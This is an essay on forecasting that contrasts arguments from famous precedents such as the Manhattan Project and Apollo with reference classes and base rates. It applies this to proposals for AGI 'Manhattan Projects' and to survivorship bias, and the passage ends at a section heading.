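# Arguing from Exceptional Precedents and Choosing Reference Classes in Technology Strategy

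## Precedents, base rates and the two ways to make a forecast

An argument from precedent supports a plan or forecast by pointing to something that has already happened. People who propose ambitious technology projects often argue this way. A typical argument is that the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, was enormous and took about three years, so a new project that needs money and people on the same scale can also succeed in a few years.

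In this argument the Manhattan Project is an exceptional precedent, a past case that someone cites because its outcome was extreme rather than typical. The premises may well be true, but they leave out how many other projects of that size people have attempted, how many of those failed and how long the rest took. A forecaster needs at least a rough idea of those numbers. Psychologists have studied since the 1970s why planners so seldom ask for them, even when someone in the same room knows the answer.

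### The curriculum team

The best-known illustration comes from Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who later won the Nobel Prize in economics. In the 1970s he persuaded officials at the Israeli Ministry of Education that high schools needed a curriculum on judgement and decision making. *Beware the ‘inside view’* describes the team that set out to write it: several experienced teachers, some psychology students, and Seymour Fox, dean of the Hebrew University's school of education and an expert on curriculum development. After a year of Friday meetings, they had written a detailed outline and a couple of chapters and run a few trial lessons. Kahneman then asked everyone to write down privately how long it would take to hand a finished draft to the ministry. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

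Kahneman next asked Fox how other teams that had developed a curriculum from scratch had fared from the same stage onward. Fox, who knew several of these teams well, estimated that about 40 per cent had never finished. He could recall none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He rated the present team slightly below average. The group debated for a few minutes and carried on as before. They finished the book eight years later, and nobody ever used it.

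Fox had written two years on his own slip of paper, like everyone else. Kahneman (2007), in *A Short Course in Thinking About Thinking*, finds this telling because Fox had all the information he needed to see that his estimate was ridiculous, but had never connected that information to the estimate.

He had made two forecasts by two methods. The first took the inside view, which means that it came from the details of the case at hand: the outline, the chapters already written, the pace so far. The second took the outside view, a forecast from the recorded outcomes of similar past cases. The earlier curriculum teams formed a reference class, a set of past cases, chosen by a stated rule, whose outcomes serve to estimate the outcome of a new one. The share of cases in a reference class that had the outcome in question is the base rate, here 40 per cent for giving up. (Some writers now use "outside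 view" more loosely, as the LessWrong entry *Inside/Outside View* notes, but the narrow sense always involves a record of outcomes.)

The story illustrates the outside view well, but it is poor evidence for it because it is a single case with a striking ending. In that sense, the story is itself something of an exceptional precedent. Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's second forecast "surely a fluke", and by 2007 he had told the story so often that he was unsure whether he remembered the event or the telling. Fox was also relying on memory, without a list of teams that anyone could check.

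### The planning fallacy

Studies that counted outcomes across many cases provide better evidence. The theory behind them goes back to Kahneman and Tversky's *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a technical report for the US Defense Department's research agency. *Intuitive Prediction* distinguishes singular information, evidence about the particular case, from distributional information, knowledge of how similar cases turned out. For a publisher forecasting the sales of a new novel, the author and plot are singular information, and the sales figures of past novels are distributional. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people rely mainly on singular information, even when it is thin and unreliable. As a result, people underestimate how long a project will take despite long experience of missed schedules. Kahneman and Tversky named this the planning fallacy.

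Part of the explanation is that small risks add up. A building opens on time only if no supplier is late, no one goes on strike, the weather holds, and so on. If there are ten such hazards, independent of one another and each with a 5 per cent chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is about 40 per cent. A planner who considers them one at a time can correctly judge each unlikely and still badly underestimate the combined risk. The completion times of earlier buildings already include the delays caused by these hazards and by others that no planner would have thought to list.

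Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, measured the effect on 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honours thesis. On average the students expected to submit in 33.9 days but took 55.5, and fewer than a third met their own date. Fewer than half met even the date they had given on the assumption that everything went as poorly as it possibly could. The average of 55.5 days understates the delay because it leaves out four students who had still not submitted when the records stopped two semesters later.

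The same data also give some support to the inside view. Predicted and actual times had a correlation of 0.77, so students who expected to need longer generally did. Students' knowledge of their own theses therefore helped predict the order in which they would finish, even though their predicted times were biased. In a later experiment, the bias disappeared when the researchers told people to connect their relevant past experience with their predictions.

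Optimism is not universal, however. Observers in the last of these experiments overestimated how long other people would take, and *Self-regulation of time* notes that researchers disagree on whether people generally guess too low or too high. Past outcomes are still useful because they can correct an error in either direction. They can also make estimates vary less. *About time* (Dodd, 2025) describes an experiment at Macquarie Business School in Australia in which 130 people estimated the duration of a repetitive maths task that was harder than it looked. One group read a detailed description of the task, a second learned how long other people had taken, and a third got no information. Both informed groups did better on average than the third, but the first group's estimates varied more widely, with some far too high and others far too low.

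What Kahneman and Tversky recommended was a correction in five steps. The forecaster chooses a reference class, estimates the average and spread of its outcomes, and makes an intuitive estimate for the case at hand. The forecaster then judges how well such estimates predict outcomes, expressed as a correlation *r* between 0 and 1, and moves the estimate towards the class average to match:

corrected estimate = class average + *r* × (intuitive estimate − class average)

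In Kahneman and Tversky's example, an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its kind sell 4,000 on average. The editor believes he could pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80 per cent of the time, which they convert to a rough correlation (*r*) of 0.6. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000, or 8,800 copies. If the editor's impressions had no predictive value, *r* would be zero and the right forecast for every book would be 4,000.

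The formula is worth checking when it is taken from a later source, because a 2003 version by Lovallo and Kahneman, reproduced in Collins's *The outside view*, applies the coefficient the wrong way round. In its example, a film executive expects sales of $95 million, the class average is $40 million, and *r* is again 0.6. The 2003 version gives $62 million, while the 1977 rule gives $73 million. Under the 2003 version, a perfectly reliable forecaster would have to abandon the forecast and predict the average.

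Kahneman and Tversky presented the procedure as a suggestion that nobody had yet systematically evaluated. They acknowledged that a forecaster who always moves towards the average will almost never predict an extraordinary result, an objection that matters a great deal for exceptional precedents. They replied that a fallible forecaster can catch the few extraordinary cases only by wrongly labelling many ordinary ones as extraordinary, and that in most situations this is not worth doing. Flyvbjerg (2013), in *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management*, likewise concedes that the outside view may miss outcomes that lie beyond all precedent. Where a single extreme outcome would outweigh everything else, missing it may do more harm than the false alarms, and the forecaster then needs the whole distribution, not just its average.

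In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) applied the idea to business. They argued that executives' forecasts are too optimistic because executives treat each decision as unique and anchor their forecasts on plans and scenarios. They recommended essentially what Fox had been asked to do, which was to find the class the problem belongs to and look at its statistics. The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg later developed this advice into reference class forecasting, in which the forecaster chooses a reference class, finds the distribution of its outcomes and places the new case in that distribution.

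### Analogies and reference classes

An analogy compares the new case with one or a few past cases, without counting how often the outcome occurred. "The Manhattan Project took three years" is an analogy. To turn it into a statement about a reference class, a forecaster would have to say which projects qualify (for example, every government research programme since 1940 above a certain share of national income), count how many reached their goal, and include enough cases to show how widely times and costs varied.

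The difference matters most when someone disagrees with the forecast. An opponent can check a reference class by looking for a programme that the selection rule should have included, or by disputing how the author scored an outcome. If the forecast rests on an analogy, the opponent can do little except offer a rival one. The same is true of a list of thirty triumphs if they were chosen because they are famous, since they are still only analogies.

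Decision makers often rely on very few cases. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* reports that the head of a major film studio said he typically used one comparable film to forecast revenue, and had never used more than two. The same article describes a private-equity team whose members expected a median return of about 50 per cent from an investment. When they filled in a table of similar investments, their figure was more than double the return on the closest ones. The exercise did not show what the investment finally earned. In a more direct test, also on private-equity decisions, Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012, *Robust analogizing and the outside view*) found that a reference class performed better than a few analogies familiar to the decision maker.

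Building a reference class doesn't have to be a large research project either. In 2004 Kalev Sepp, a former US special-forces officer, compiled a list of 53 counterinsurgency conflicts that resembled the war in Iraq, with the strategy and outcome of each. According to McKinsey Quarterly, this took him little more than 36 hours.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

A base rate is a starting point, and the forecaster usually knows something more about the case. Bayes' rule states how far a new piece of evidence should move a probability. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. A 40 per cent chance of failure means odds of 40 to 60, or 2 to 3. The rule is then a single multiplication:

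new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if another is. In this case, the evidence is Fox's remark that the team was below average. If, to use invented figures, 60 per cent of the teams that gave up had been below average, against 40 per cent of the teams that finished, the likelihood ratio in favour of failure is 60/40, or 1.5. A 40 per cent chance of failure is odds of 2/3, and multiplying that by 1.5 gives odds of 1, or a 50 per cent chance. Kahneman and Lovallo also wrote of "an even chance of failure" in their account of the episode, which the LessWrong post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* reprints, but they did not explain why they raised the figure from 40 per cent.

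The chapters that the team had already written, by contrast, left the odds of success unchanged, though they must have felt like strong evidence. Kahneman had asked Fox about teams at a comparable stage, so the teams that later gave up had made about as much progress as those that finished. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a likelihood ratio of 1. Similarly, the admired features of a famous success, such as generous funding or a gifted director, count in favour of a new project only to the extent that they were more common among successes than among failures. A person who has studied only the successes cannot know whether they were.

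Kahneman and Tversky distinguish base rates from priors. A base rate is data about past cases, while a prior, in Bayesian terms, is the probability a person held before the latest evidence arrived. A base rate often makes a good prior, but people also hold priors that aren't based on any record of past cases.

### Why technology strategy attracts arguments from precedent

A weather forecaster predicts the temperature every day and finds out the next day whether the prediction was right. Kahneman and Tversky credited this repetition and feedback for the match between forecasters' stated confidence and their results. When other people in studies gave ranges that were supposed to contain the true value 98 per cent of the time, the value typically fell outside the range in more than a quarter of cases. A government or company may decide on a major technology programme only once in a decade. The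 sums are too large for practice runs, and the result comes in years later, often after the people who made the forecast have moved on. Because decision-makers have so little chance to learn the frequencies from experience, they rely on the case that everyone remembers.

Planners also tend to believe that their own project has no real predecessors. For *The Uniqueness Trap*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues asked managers of 219 IT projects how far they agreed that their project was unique and therefore hard to compare with others. For all 59 projects that scored seven or more out of ten, the researchers found a similar earlier project in the same organisation or industry. One manager gave a ten to a project that installed a standard warehouse package for the first time in the Czech Republic, though the company had already installed it in nearly 1,000 other places. Projects with the highest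 score overran their budgets by 45 percentage points more than those with the lowest. The researchers blame the belief in uniqueness for this, but they interviewed the managers after the projects had ended, and a manager whose project went badly has a reason to remember it as unusual.

A project's backers can believe it is unique and still argue from precedent. They can dismiss the usual rate of failure by calling the project unique, then cite the Manhattan Project to someone who doubts that it is possible.

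Surviving records also favour successes. A successful programme leaves products, memoirs and sometimes a museum, while an abandoned one may leave a few files its owners are reluctant to share. For the working paper behind the IT study, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2024, *Uniqueness Bias*) contacted 365 organisations, and only 34 had relevant data they were willing to share. The researchers accepted only completed projects, and they warn that organisations with good records are probably better managed than most. Memory has similar gaps. Fox knew about the curriculum teams that had given up but had never noticed how many there were until Kahneman asked.

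## Working out what a famous precedent is meant to prove

People who cite the Manhattan Project rarely spell out what follows from it. "We built the bomb in three years" might be meant to show that a new project can succeed, that it probably will, that it should be run in a particular way, or that its schedule and budget should be based on the Manhattan Project's. These claims need different evidence, so the first step is to restate the argument as one of them.

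- *Something is possible.* One real case is enough, because a single exception refutes a general denial such as "no government can create a new industry in secret". The case must be an exception to the very thing that someone denied, though. The bomb proved that a crash programme could produce a bomb, but it didn't prove that some other machine is possible.
- *Success is likely.* This needs a base rate, and so a reference class that includes the failures.
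- *A certain method works.* The advocate needs the outcomes of projects that used the method and of comparable projects that did not.
- *A certain speed or scale is attainable.* One case shows that somebody reached it once, under the conditions of the time. Applying it to a new project takes a measured quantity, and a reason to think that whatever limited the earlier project will not limit the new one more tightly.

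How quickly the Manhattan Project produced a bomb depends on the starting date. President Roosevelt approved the atomic programme on 9 October 1941, less than four years before Hiroshima. Albert Einstein had signed a letter urging him to act more than two years earlier, in August 1939. The physicist Leo Szilard had thought of a nuclear chain reaction in September 1933, which, as Bernstein notes in *Leo Szilard*, was 12 years before the United States dropped the bomb. For a planner whose own project is still only an idea, 1933 is the comparable starting date.

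### The conditions of the original projects

Apollo, the programme that landed Americans on the moon, is the other favourite precedent. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009) compares both with American energy research after the oil crises of the 1970s, which most people consider less successful. Live Science reports the main figures in *Obama's Energy Plan Faces Tough Road, History Suggests*. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each took 0.4 per cent of US gross domestic product (GDP) in their peak years, while energy research never took more than 0.1 per cent. In 2008 dollars the gap is narrower, at about $4.4 billion a year for the Manhattan Project, $7 billion for Apollo and just under $3.4 billion for energy research.

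Stine's comparison is more informative than the two successes alone because it includes energy research, which disappointed. With only three cases, however, it is hard to tell why energy research did worse. It received a smaller share of national income, but it also had no single end point. A new fuel also has to sell at a price people will pay, whereas the government was the only customer for a bomb or a moon landing.

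A blog post on the same report, *Could a new "Manhattan Project" produce radically new energy sources?* (2010), adds another condition, which is that both projects were narrow feats of engineering based on well-developed science. That is truer of Apollo than of the bomb, which Roosevelt approved fourteen months before anyone had produced a self-sustaining chain reaction. But by then physicists had discovered fission, and a British study had concluded that a bomb was feasible. Both projects also had goals that anyone could tell had been met.

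### The Manhattan Project in AI strategy

Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), in *IV. The Project*, predicts that the US government will take charge of building superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than humans. He expects some form of government project by 2027 or 2028. Before then, he writes, everyone in Washington will be asking, "do we need an AGI Manhattan Project?" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across intellectual work generally.)

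Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at OpenAI, describes his main claim as "not normative, but descriptive", so he is arguing about what is likely to happen. His template is the period from 1939 to 1941, when Szilard saw the danger early, sceptical scientists came round as results arrived, and the government acted once most of them were convinced. Aschenbrenner adds the Covid-19 pandemic, when weeks of inaction gave way to emergency spending of more than 10 per cent of GDP.

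In both of these cases, a government eventually did something dramatic. To estimate how often that happens, a forecaster would have to list the times experts told a government that a technology or threat was decisive, including those when the government did little or left the work to companies. Aschenbrenner's other arguments, about espionage and about who should command so powerful a technology, depend on his view that AGI is "more like nukes than the internet". If that view is right, government control is a reasonable forecast even without the story of 1941, but if it is wrong, the story is about a different kind of technology from AGI.

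The Manhattan Project is also too small to be a precedent for the spending Aschenbrenner expects, which runs to trillions of dollars. In 2024, 0.4 per cent of US GDP was a little under $120 billion, while $1 trillion spread over five years would be $200 billion a year. The pandemic spending was large enough, but much of it was relief for households and firms, which is a different task from building data centres. Aschenbrenner also mentions that the B-29 bomber cost more than the atomic bomb. Strategists seldom call for a B-29 project for AI, which suggests that they choose the precedent more for its outcome than its size.

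The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission, which advises Congress on relations with China, asked for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and for a "DX" rating for AI supplies, which puts a defence order ahead of others. The comparison is mainly meant to show that a method works, namely that concentrated federal money and priority access to supplies will produce AGI, and produce it first. Supporting that claim would take evidence from other programmes with similar powers. Axios (2025), which interviewed two of the commissioners, reported a broad bipartisan appetite for outcompeting China. That may explain the comparison's appeal, but it is not evidence that the method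 works.

The commission's goal is also unclear. It defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" human capabilities across all cognitive domains, and added that such systems would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that exactly equalled the best human experts would meet the first condition but not the second.

A year later, President Trump used the comparison in an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). The order called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", using AI and federal data to speed up science. This is a claim about scale, so it is easy to check against the budget. Scientific American pointed out that the order set no defined budget and followed massive cuts to federal agencies' research grants. Many of its provisions were "subject to available appropriations".

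The Genesis Mission order asked for a list of at least 20 challenges, in fields from biotechnology to nuclear fusion, rather than setting one goal. *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) gives the overall aim as doubling the productivity and impact of American research, which people could measure in many ways. The mission compares well with the other proposals on whether the science was already known, because it mostly applies kinds of AI that already existed.

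| Project | Science at the start | Money | Finish line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Fission known, chain reaction not yet achieved | 0.4% of GDP at peak | A working bomb |
| Apollo | Well developed | 0.4% of GDP at peak | A crew on the moon and safely home |
| Aschenbrenner's forecast | Extrapolated trends in AI capability | Trillions of dollars expected | Superintelligence |
| The commission's proposal | Not part of the recommendation | Multiyear funding, no sum in the recommendation | AGI, with an ambiguous definition |
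| Genesis Mission | Existing AI methods applied to research | No defined budget | At least 20 challenges |

A new project that lacks one of these conditions may still succeed. But whoever cites the precedent has to explain why the missing condition doesn't matter, or what will take its place.

### Lessons about method

Dominic Cummings, a British political strategist, makes a more careful argument about method in *On the referendum #31* (2019). He believes governments could gain enormously by "learning from extreme successes". He attributes the success of the Manhattan Project, the American intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) programme of the 1950s and Apollo to systems management, a way of coordinating many specialised teams so that the parts they produce fit together. He thinks the same lessons apply to building "a Manhattan Project for safe AGI".

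Three successes with a shared method would be weak evidence on their own, but Cummings also compares NASA before, during and after its use of the method. In his account, the space agency was a mess until the engineer George Mueller introduced it, and went back to being an ordinary bureaucracy after he left. This is some evidence for the method, but it is weaker because NASA's budget was also rising steeply when Mueller arrived. Cummings also blames the failed launch of President Obama's health-insurance system on a lack of systems management, a diagnosis that investigators reached after the failure.

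Advocates of a "grand strategy" for AI risk on the Effective Altruism Forum cite a longer list of precedents, including the Manhattan Project, Apollo, the Marshall Plan and the eradication of smallpox. The lessons they draw include unity of purpose, adaptability and good management of resources, and they say other strategies failed because people neglected these principles. But almost any success looks adaptable in retrospect, and almost any failure badly managed. To test the idea, someone who did not know the outcomes would have to score a set of projects for adaptability, then check whether those with high scores succeeded more often.

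### Races against rivals who had dropped out

Cummings admires the ICBM programme for its management, but Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* (2022) uses it as a warning. Belfield, who works on global catastrophic risk, argues that the US rushed both the Manhattan Project and the missile programme to beat rivals who had decided not to race.

American scientists feared a German bomb, but Hitler decided against an atomic programme in June 1942. German physicists thought a bomb would take three to four years, too long to affect the war, and armaments factories needed the materials and workers. In 1957, after the Soviet Union had tested an ICBM and launched the satellite Sputnik, the Gaither Report, an official American study, warned of a "missile gap". Intelligence agencies predicted hundreds of Soviet ICBMs within a few years. But the Soviets had decided in 1958 against a build-up.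 In 1961 a new American estimate put their force at four missiles, when the United States had about forty.

Belfield concludes that both sprints mainly made dangerous weapons arrive sooner, the bomb by perhaps a decade and the missiles by around five years. He worries that people concerned about AI safety will support a sprint to AGI out of a similar mistaken fear, most likely of China.

Belfield's dates support a narrower lesson. Roosevelt approved the atomic programme eight months before Hitler turned one down, and the Gaither Report of November 1957 also came before the Soviet decision, so neither rival had dropped out when the Americans began to sprint. One commenter suggested that the moral might be to keep checking that the race is still on. Belfield replied that there had been a race of sorts until 1942, though not an intense one.

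Another commenter saw hindsight bias in the essay, arguing that the risk of a Nazi monopoly on the bomb justified the project given what people knew at the time. Belfield agreed that the scientists were "arguably right, ex ante", but put more weight on what happened after better information arrived. The physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned after learning in late 1944 that there was no German bomb programme, but no other scientist did. The missile build-up also continued after better information arrived in 1961.

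A third commenter objected that Belfield's two main cases both supported his view, while he mentioned contrary cases only briefly. For example, American officials had expected the Soviet Union to need a decade to build a bomb, but it tested one in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. An essay that began with that mistake could warn just as vividly against complacency. Belfield accepted that he had not defined a set of cases and that critics could accuse him of selection on the outcome, or choosing cases because of how they turned out. He had meant readers to remember that "this was an outcome", not that it was the most common one. By his own account, then, he was claiming that mistaken races are possible, which two cases are more than enough to show.

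Aschenbrenner and Belfield thus draw opposite lessons from the same events. Aschenbrenner stresses the delay. After Einstein's letter, Enrico Fermi, the physicist who later built the first reactor, received only $6,000 for his research, and Szilard believed that official sluggishness had delayed the work by at least a year. Aschenbrenner concludes that an earlier start would be better for AI. Belfield stresses the absence of a rival, and would have people confirm that there is a race before they join it. Both describe things that happened, but whether to start an AGI sprint depends partly on what China is doing now, which the events of the 1940s cannot show. Belfield suggests evidence that could help, such as government spending, the location and use of computing hardware, and leading researchers who suddenly stop publishing.

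### Rutherford's moonshine

People who want to show that experts underestimate new technology often tell a story about Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus. On 11 September 1933 he told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". According to The New York Review of Books, Leo Szilard objected that even Rutherford could not know what someone else might invent. Soon afterwards, while waiting to cross a London street, Szilard thought of the chain reaction. If some element released two neutrons each time it absorbed one, a large enough mass of it could keep the reaction going.

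The usual story makes Rutherford look more foolish than he was. *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on a physics blog, quotes the report in *The Times*, in which Rutherford was discussing the processes then available. Physicists were splitting atoms with beams of protons, and on average this took more energy than it released, so his remark was reasonable for that method. Two days after the speech, a New Zealand newspaper, the Ashburton Guardian, printed a cable as *Splitting the Atom* (1933). The cable omitted the qualification about available processes and reported that experiments had proved hopes of atomic energy to be moonshine. According to *Advent calendar #23*, the historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford knew neutrons might release the energy and played down the prospect because he feared a terrible weapon, in which case his remark was not a mistake.

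Szilard did not yet know how to produce a chain reaction either. In an interview on Web of Stories, a fellow physicist recalls that Szilard hoped to use beryllium but found by experiment that it did not work. He needed the fission of uranium, which nobody discovered until the end of 1938. Szilard was still right in 1933 that there might be methods beyond the known ones, which Rutherford had judged correctly.

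*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website of a book about the danger from AI, continues the story. Szilard took his idea to the physicist Isidor Rabi, who asked Fermi what he thought. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" When pressed to explain, he said there was a remote possibility, perhaps 10 per cent. Rabi replied that 10 per cent is not remote if it means that we may die of it, and Fermi reconsidered.

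*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* draws two main morals. The first is that people can sometimes recognise a coming technology before everyone else does, and one case is enough to establish that. The second is that initial intuitions are "often not a good guide" to drastic change, even among experts. This is a claim about frequency, so supporting it requires counting cases. Nor does the chain reaction that followed refute Fermi's estimate of 10 per cent, since things with a 10 per cent chance should happen one time in ten. Showing that Fermi was a poor judge of such things would require a record of many similar estimates.

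Rutherford's remark, taken as a mistake, shows only that experts sometimes dismiss things that are possible, so their dismissal should never reduce the probability to zero. How far the probability should fall depends on how often experts dismiss possible and impossible ideas. Suppose, with invented figures, that they dismiss 90 per cent of impossible ideas and 10 per cent of possible ones. By Bayes' rule, a dismissal then multiplies the odds that an idea is possible by 10/90, or 1/9, so even odds fall to a 10 per cent chance. If experts instead dismiss 60 per cent of possible ideas, the multiplier is 60/90, or 2/3, and even odds fall only to a 40 per cent chance. Rutherford's remark is compatible with both sets of figures. Working out which is closer to the truth would take a collection of expert dismissals, including the many correct ones that nobody now quotes.

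### What famous precedents are good for

Famous cases are most useful against claims of impossibility, which are common in arguments about technology. Someone who believes that governments cannot carry out a vast technical project quickly has to account for the Manhattan Project and Apollo. The sceptic can give up the claim or narrow it, perhaps by arguing that governments can no longer do it. According to Cummings, Mueller took a similar view late in life, saying that Apollo would be impossible under present procurement rules, except as a secret programme. The argument is then about a particular set of rules, which people can examine and might change, rather than about what governments can do in general.

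Famous cases can also suggest mechanisms. The Manhattan Project pursued several ways of making bomb material at once, so that trouble with one would not stop the rest. The same approach should help another project if it can fund several routes and they are unlikely to fail for the same reason. Belfield's history suggests that secrecy can work against good decisions. Officials classified the 1961 missile estimate above Top Secret, so the error it corrected survived in public debate. Rotblat, under threat of deportation, kept his reasons for leaving the Manhattan Project to himself, so his colleagues had one less reason to ask whether they should leave too. Even without knowing how often secrecy has done such damage, people planning a secret AI project could arrange for someone with full access to challenge the intelligence about rivals. To find out whether parallel routes or secrecy usually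 have these effects, they would need to look at other programmes, including obscure ones that failed.

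## Checking for the failures that were left out

A list of true cases can be nearly worthless as evidence of how often something happens if the author chose them by their outcome, as Belfield conceded he did in his essay on mistaken races. The list's value as evidence depends on how the author found the cases and how many there were to choose from.

### What a chosen list is worth

Suppose there have been 100 past programmes like a proposed one. One person thinks each had a 5 per cent chance of success, another thinks 40 per cent, and both treat the programmes as independent. They then see five of the programmes, all successes.

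If someone drew the five at random, the probability of getting five successes is 0.05⁵ at the lower rate, about 3 in 10 million, and 0.40⁵ at the higher rate, about 1 in 100. The likelihood ratio in favour of the higher rate is

(0.40 / 0.05)⁵ = 8⁵ = 32,768

so a person who began with even odds should now be almost certain of the higher rate.

Now suppose that an advocate looked through all 100 programmes and picked five successes. The advocate could do this whenever at least five existed, so that is all the list shows. At the higher rate there would be about 40 successes, and the chance of at least five is practically 1. At the lower rate, the chance of exactly *k* successes is

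C(100, *k*) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* programmes from 100. For *k* = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 this gives 0.006, 0.031, 0.081, 0.140 and 0.178, which add up to 0.436. The chance of five or more is therefore 0.564, and the likelihood ratio is 1/0.564, or about 1.8. Even odds rise only to a 64 per cent chance that the higher rate is right.

| Evidence | Chance if the rate is 5% | Chance if the rate is 40% | Ratio favouring 40% |
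|---|---|---|---|
| Five random draws, all successes | 0.0000003 | 0.01 | 32,768 |
| Five successes picked from 100 | 0.56 | almost 1 | 1.8 |
| Five successes picked from 200 | 0.97 | almost 1 | 1.03 |
| Ten successes picked from 100 | 0.03 | almost 1 | 35 |

The last two rows show why the size of the pool matters. Five examples from 200 attempts are almost no evidence, while ten from 100 are fairly good evidence, even though an advocate picked them. So it helps to ask the advocate for a sixth example, and a tenth. If the true rate were 40 per cent, there would be dozens to name, so if the advocate has searched thoroughly and runs out at five, that is evidence for the lower rate.

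### Learning from winners

Warning people that examples are one-sided does not seem to help much. In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) showed online participants five start-ups that had reached billion-dollar valuations. One group saw five founders who had graduated from college. Another saw the same five companies, but with founders who had dropped out. Both groups also read that there were plenty of examples of the opposite kind, and had to acknowledge this. They then bet, for a possible $1 bonus, on whether a graduate or a dropout was more likely to found the next such company. Those who had seen dropouts were 55 percentage points more likely to bet on the dropout than those who had seen graduates. Most participants reported medium to high confidence, and many wrote explanations of why their choice made sense. The stakes were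 small and participants had little other information, so an experienced investor might do better. But the experiment also left out the vivid storytelling that makes success stories persuasive.

Managers who study real companies face a less obvious problem, because many of the failures have disappeared. In *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003), Jerker Denrell showed that this can make a risky practice look beneficial when it has no effect on average performance. Suppose that 100 cautious firms each earn a return of 5 per cent. Another 100 firms each stake everything on one product, and half earn 25 per cent while half lose 15 per cent. The average return is 5 per cent in both groups. But if the firms that lost money close, managers who study the survivors will see bold firms earning five times as much as cautious ones.

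Finding the failed firms solves only part of the problem. Denrell told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2004) that people call essentially the same decision visionary if it turns out well and reckless if it turns out badly.

Forecasters can also benefit from this kind of selection. Denrell and Christina Fang's *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) used a formal model to show that correctly predicting an extreme success may be a sign of poor judgement. Extreme outcomes are rare, so a forecaster who considers all the available information seldom predicts one. According to NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, forecasters who overreact to signals predict extreme outcomes more often, so they are also more likely to predict one correctly.

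In another invented example, 10 of 1,000 new products become hits. A careful forecaster names five hits and is right about three, while an excitable one names 200 and is right about eight. The excitable forecaster has more successes to point to, but was wrong about 194 products, counting both false alarms and missed hits, compared with nine for the careful forecaster.

Denrell and Fang found the same pattern in two laboratory experiments and in forecasts of interest rates and inflation published by the Wall Street Journal. Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* describes the forecasts as quarterly and spanning three years. In an interview, *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013), Denrell said that the analyst who correctly predicted the most unusual events, six in all, had the worst overall record. That analyst's forecasts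 missed by 41.5 per cent on average, against 17.4 per cent for the others. Another forecaster, Sung Won Sohn, was the most accurate in the final period because he predicted high inflation when most others did not, a hunch he credited to a visit to a maker of $250 jeans. He had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous periods.

These two people are extreme cases themselves, so the model and the wider data are better evidence than their stories. Accuracy also isn't all that matters. An investor who put one dollar into every product either forecaster named, and got back $100 for each hit, would make $600 from the excitable forecaster's list and $295 from the careful one's. But someone who wants to know whether the next prediction will come true should look at the whole record. Szilard's foresight about the chain reaction is a reason to trust his view of another technology only if his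 other predictions were good too.

### Choosing a region or an end date

A researcher can select cases by their outcome without meaning to. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, retested several political science arguments on broader sets of cases. One argument was that repressing labour helps an economy grow. Many scholars had concluded this because Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico all grew fast while their governments tightly controlled workers.

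Geddes used US State Department human-rights reports to score labour repression in developing countries from 1 (free unions) to 4 (unions illegal or wholly controlled, or very severe violence against workers), then compared the scores with growth in income per person between 1960 and 1982. Within East Asia, repression statistically accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in growth. Across the developing world it accounted for 7 per cent, and the more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly.

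Scholars who chose to study East Asia came close to choosing winners without meaning to, because countries there grew by an average of 5.2 per cent a year, against 2.2 per cent in Latin America and 1.0 per cent in Africa. The same can happen to someone who surveys "programmes that historians have written books about". Geddes noted that such a simple comparison could not refute the theory, since other differences between countries might hide a real effect. The comparison did show that the original evidence for the theory was weak.

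Geddes also examined Theda Skocpol's theory of revolutions, which Skocpol had built mainly on the French, Russian and Chinese cases. Part of the theory was that foreign military threats set off revolutionary crises. In Latin American countries with the class and village structures the theory requires, Geddes found seven serious defeats in war that were not followed by a revolution within 20 years, and only one, in Bolivia, that was. Mexico and Nicaragua had revolutions without a recent defeat. Those two cases are weak evidence against Skocpol, because a country can face a threat without losing a war, but the seven defeats suggest that threats usually pass without a revolution.

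The end date of a data series can matter just as much. The economist Albert Hirschman argued from Chile's history that inflation would come under control as rival groups learned that their competition was futile. His figures stopped in 1961, after inflation had fallen from 33 per cent in both 1958 and 1959 to 5 per cent in 1960 and 10 per cent in 1961. Geddes extended the series to 1972 and found no sign of the learning that Hirschman described. She attributed the two years of low inflation to the policies of one conservative government. A technology forecaster runs the same risk when the last two points on a chart prompted the forecast.

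### The dispute over the hiding hand

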